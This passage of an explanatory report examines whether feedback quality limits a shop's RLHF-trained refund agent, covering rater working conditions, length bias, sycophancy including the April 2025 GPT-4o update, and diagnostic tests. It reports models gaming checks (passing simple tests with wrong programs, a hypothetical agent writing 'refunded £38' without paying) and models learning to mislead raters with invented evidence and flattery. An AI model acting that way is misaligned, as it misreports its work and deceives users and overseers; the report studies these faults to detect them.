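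The shop doesn't need mathematicians, but it has few staff. If ten people can each spare ten hours a week, the first 10,000 pairs will take 25 weeks under the human plan. By then, the oldest labels may be out of date. The mixed plan needs 500 hours for the same batch, or five weeks. For a shop that updates its agent every month or two, the shorter wait may matter as much as the money.

### Rushed and unstable work

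Data companies often hire people by the task and can change the terms at any time. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert, identified as Victoria, who worked on a leading AI laboratory's project through one of these companies. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers received no pay for tasks that overran. The project's workforce also tripled. Victoria went from 20 paid hours a week to a total of three over her last two weeks, and spent much of the remaining time refreshing her screen in the hope of finding a task.

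The marking criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Victoria left after about two months. Another worker, Deniz, had spent two years on a project for the Russian company Yandex when all 30 members of his team learned by email that it was over.

Some of these complaints have reached the courts. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about workers' employment status, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material. Surge AI faces claims of unpaid wages, and Mercor faces lawsuits over a security breach that exposed recorded interviews and images of workers' screens. Bianet also mentions research at Utrecht University that links unpredictable work to anxiety and burnout, though the research mostly covered simpler, lower-paid tasks.

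These accounts show how the work can harm people but don't measure its effect on the labels, though there are good reasons to expect one. A rater who loses her pay after two minutes has little reason to open the order record, and can easily guess that the more fluent reply is better. When criteria change without explanation, labels from different weeks follow different rules. When experienced raters leave, their replacements have to learn the unclear cases again.

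Raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* produced more useful labels when they had search engines and language models. Looking things up takes time, so a strict time limit could remove much of that benefit. This is the closest evidence on the effect of time limits, but it is indirect because the experiment varied raters' tools and did not rush anyone.

Even a moderate loss of accuracy would make rushed labels expensive. Suppose raters are right 75 per cent of the time when they have five minutes, and 65 per cent when they have two and a half. At $60 an hour, a rushed judgement costs $2.50 instead of $5. The majority of three careful raters is right 84 per cent of the time and costs $15. Matching that accuracy takes 11 rushed raters and costs $27.50. If raters all guess from the same cue, such as a confident tone, adding more of them may not help at all.

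Before signing a contract, the shop could test how much time its raters need. It could randomly split 200 gold-set pairs into two halves and give raters five minutes per pair in one half and two and a half minutes in the other, paying them by the hour. If ten raters each label all 200 pairs, the test takes 125 hours of rater time and costs $7,500. If accuracy hardly differs between the halves, the shorter limit would halve the cost of the remaining labels.

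## Telling whether feedback is what limits the model

More careful labels are worth paying for only if poor labels are limiting the agent's performance. The agent might instead lack the ability to do the task, train on the wrong customer messages, or fail to learn from good labels because its training settings are poor. Flawed feedback often affects the agent's behaviour in recognisable ways, so the shop can start by looking at what the agent does wrong.

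### Longer answers

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare a small model's answers to three creative prompts. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always preferred it. The longer answer may have been better, as a longer travel blog can be, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with human labels in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer and often disagreed with those who had chosen the shorter one. People also tended to choose longer answers, so human labels would probably reduce the bias but not remove it.

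One sign that feedback is limiting the model is that its answers get longer during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled Qwen3 8B's average answer on Arena-Hard from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A reward that took length into account raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not need the extra length.

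Longer answers are sometimes better, so an increase in length alone doesn't prove that the feedback is at fault. The test is to correct for length and see whether the improvement remains. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), earlier work found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning in chat. Correcting AlpacaEval for length also raised its agreement with a ranking based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The shop could test its judge on gold-set pairs where the better reply is longer and on pairs where it is shorter. If the judge is right on 95 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, it has a length bias.

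Correcting one bias can create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against a reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The researchers think the model learned a confident tone because the reward model also scores that trait highly. Shorter answers also leave less room for caveats and reasoning, which could have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

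Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved to another trait. The difference appears only in what the newly trained model writes. They surveyed 30 published fixes, and none was reported with the evidence needed to tell. After correcting for length, the shop should therefore check the new agent's replies for accuracy, confidence and flattery as well. For example, an agent trained to be brief might promise a refund "on Thursday" instead of "within five working days".

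### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it shouldn't. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

Users reward flattery even when it harms their judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more balanced one. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the flattering model more. In the paper's 2025 preprint, the difference in rated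 quality was 9 per cent in each of two experiments.

A preference of that size can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much optimisation changes the share of replies that agree with a user's false belief. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply has a score $\Delta$ higher than every correcting one. If the reference model agrees in a share $p$ of its replies, the best policy agrees in a share

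$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. Suppose a customer wrongly insists that she has 60 days to change her mind, and the reference model agrees with her 30 per cent of the time. If raters choose the agreeing reply in 62 per cent of comparisons, $\Delta$ is 0.5. The agreeing share rises to 41 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and to 98 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training would stop short of this. The analysis already assumes unlimited labels, so collecting more from the same raters would not help.

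The average strength of the raters' preferences matters more than how often they choose flattery. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons they choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time, and in the tenth they choose the correction 99 per cent of the time. The average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply are then slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction overall.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then sampled several ordinary replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, agreement with the wrong answer became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had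 a higher average score, and less common on the others.

This gives the shop a test that needs no training. It can write 100 customer messages that each contain a false claim about the rules, then compare the agent's single replies with the one the reward model scores highest out of 16. If the selected replies agree with the customer more often, the reward model gives flattery higher scores. If the agent often agrees but selection makes no difference, the habit probably has another source, such as the example answers in supervised fine-tuning.

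### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. Four days later, it started withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

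Before OpenAI released the update, its evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the launch process measured flattery specifically. OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the positive response from users.

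By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for flattery before each launch and to block a release over behaviour problems even when users respond well.

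The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured the same kind of approval that had probably helped cause it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, but they have not tested this. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update minus the new signal from the buttons, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. If the shop uses customer satisfaction scores to train its agent, it needs a different measure to tell whether the training worked.

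### Mistakes that raters miss

A reply can also win approval because its mistake is hard to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two older seven-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

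| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model for general chat | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence. The raters spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers as on the original ones, so they were not making less effort.

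One sign that feedback is limiting the model is that approval rises but accuracy does not. Experts with enough time and the right records can check for this by judging the same answers. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which shows that the imperfect reward had been a limit and that the training method could work.

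AI assistance might help raters find such mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
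| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

The researchers tried nine kinds of help on the hard sentences. Only the search results with selected evidence significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent for individual raters. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better where the AI was right but worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. In a later round, after practice had made the pool of raters more accurate, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

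Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, are more sceptical. In separate experiments, they tested two simple forms of help, reading arguments for both answers and searching the internet, with people who knew that the AI, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. Neither improved accuracy overall. The arguments did help where GPT-4 was wrong, but searching the internet to check GPT-4's answers made people more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. They also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study and found that people had probably done well partly by answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest.

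Both papers suggest that AI help works best where people have something to add. The shop could show its raters the order record and the relevant clause of the returns policy, but withhold the AI judge's verdict until they have decided for themselves. It should measure the benefit of AI help separately on cases where the judge is wrong, because a good average can hide raters who copy the judge.

### Passing a check without doing the task

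A confident tone doesn't affect an automatic check, but an agent can still learn to pass the check without doing the task. In an earlier experiment, a model wrote the word "python" instead of solving arithmetic problems. Wen and colleagues' programming model is a less obvious case. It received a reward of 1 if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

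After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had no access to those tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made evaluators rely more on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program.

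The symptom is a pass rate that rises while the work gets no better. Holding back a few tests will not always expose this, because a model can learn to pass simple tests in general, so the held-back tests have to be harder or of a different kind. Suppose the shop's check looks for the right amount in the note the agent writes when it closes a case. The agent could learn to write "refunded £38" without paying anything. If 96 per cent of notes give the right amount but the payment records show the right refund in only 80 per cent of cases, the check is at fault.

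### Five tests

When the cause isn't obvious from the agent's behaviour, five tests can narrow it down. The shop should run each test separately for every type of case, since an average across types can combine faults with different causes.

| Test | Result that points to feedback | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the training labels with the gold set | Many labels are wrong, or the errors lean one way | The labels are right, which leaves ability, prompts or optimisation |
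| Compare the training score with blind expert ratings | The score rises but the ratings don't | Both stay flat, which suggests ability or optimisation |
| Retrain on the same prompts and responses with better labels | The agent clearly improves | Nothing changes |
| Compare doubling the data with improving it | Better labels help much more than extra data | New prompts help more, which suggests gaps in the prompts, or neither change helps, which suggests ability or optimisation |
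| Tell the agent exactly what is wrong with its reply | It repairs the reply, so it has the ability and something in training failed to teach it | It still fails, which suggests a lack of ability |

For the second test, the experts should not know which version of the agent wrote a reply, and they need enough time to consult the order record. Because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, the shop should look at how both measures change from one version of the agent to the next. The retraining tests must change only the labels or the amount of data. Repeating each run with a different random seed shows how much results vary by chance.

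If extra data help about as much as better labels, the likely cause is random errors or a shortage of examples. The run-time test isn't conclusive by itself either, because *Feedback Friction* found that even strong models sometimes fail to use correct feedback. To tell whether the problem is the agent's ability or its optimisation, the shop can sample 16 replies to each message. If a correct reply rarely appears, the agent probably can't do the task. If one usually appears but training doesn't make such replies more common, the shop should check the training settings, such as the strength of the penalty.

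### Results for the refund agent

Suppose the agent has stopped improving. The shop tests it on 200 new cases of each of four types. For the retraining tests, the shop builds a set of 2,000 pairs, 500 of each type, and three people with access to the order records relabel every pair. All the numbers are invented. The last column weights each type by how often it occurs.

| Measure | Change of mind | Late damage claims | Orders with several items | Vague messages | All cases |
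|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 100% |
| Current agent's replies that experts accept | 92% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 77% |
| Current agent's replies that the AI judge accepts | 93% | 88% | 57% | 62% | 84% |
| Training labels that match the gold set | 94% | 60% | 93% | 92% | 89% |
| Experts accept after retraining on 2,000 pairs, old labels | 90% | 51% | 54% | 79% | 78% |
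| Experts accept after retraining on the same pairs, better labels | 91% | 80% | 55% | 80% | 83% |
| Experts accept after retraining on 4,000 pairs, old labels | 91% | 50% | 55% | 84% | 79% |
| Experts accept after the current agent learns its exact fault | 98% | 94% | 62% | 90% | 91% |

Each type has 200 cases, so in the three harder types, a difference of less than about 10 points between two agents could be due to chance.

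Feedback is what limits the agent on late damage claims. The AI judge accepts 88 per cent of the agent's replies, but experts accept only 50 per cent. Better labels raise the result from 51 to 80 per cent, while doubling the number of old labels does not change it. The agent can repair nearly all its mistakes when told what they are.

Orders with several items have good labels, and the judge largely agrees with the experts. Better labels and more data make no difference, and the agent seldom recovers even when told what is wrong. When the shop samples 16 replies to each of these messages, only 60 per cent of the messages get at least one correct reply, so the agent probably can't do the sums reliably. A calculator or a stronger model would help more than new labels.

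For vague messages, the problem is the choice of prompts. The original dataset had only 100 pairs of this type. When the shop trains on 500, with the same kind of labels, results improve from 60 to 79 per cent. The judge was already competent to label these pairs, but the agent had too few of them to learn from.

The shop would miss most of this if it looked only at the last column, where 89 per cent of labels are right and better labels add five points. It could also save money by running the cheapest tests first. At $5 per judgement, relabelling all 2,000 pairs costs $30,000, but the gold set and the expert ratings already point to late damage claims, and relabelling those 500 pairs costs $7,500.

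### Why feedback is not a simple ceiling

An agent can do better than the judges whose feedback it learns from, because training averages out random errors. For example, an agent trained on labels that are 75 per cent right can be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

Doubling the number of labels did not help with the shop's late damage claims, though it should have if the 40 per cent of labels that are wrong were random errors. The shop therefore reads the wrong labels and finds that the AI judge recognises damage when a customer writes "damaged" but not when she writes "cracked" or "leaking", and that it consistently prefers a refusal in those cases. More labels from this judge would train the agent more strongly to refuse such claims.

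The agent cannot learn from this feedback alone that it should refund a cracked kettle, because the feedback doesn't distinguish the judge's mistake from what the shop wants. It might still get some of these cases right from what it learned in pretraining, and a strong penalty for diverging from the reference model would help preserve that knowledge. A second source of feedback can also limit a bias, as OpenAI's main reward signal did until the thumbs-up data weakened its influence. The shop could add a line to the judge's prompt saying that cracks, leaks and missing parts count as damage, then relabel the late claims and check the new labels against the gold set.
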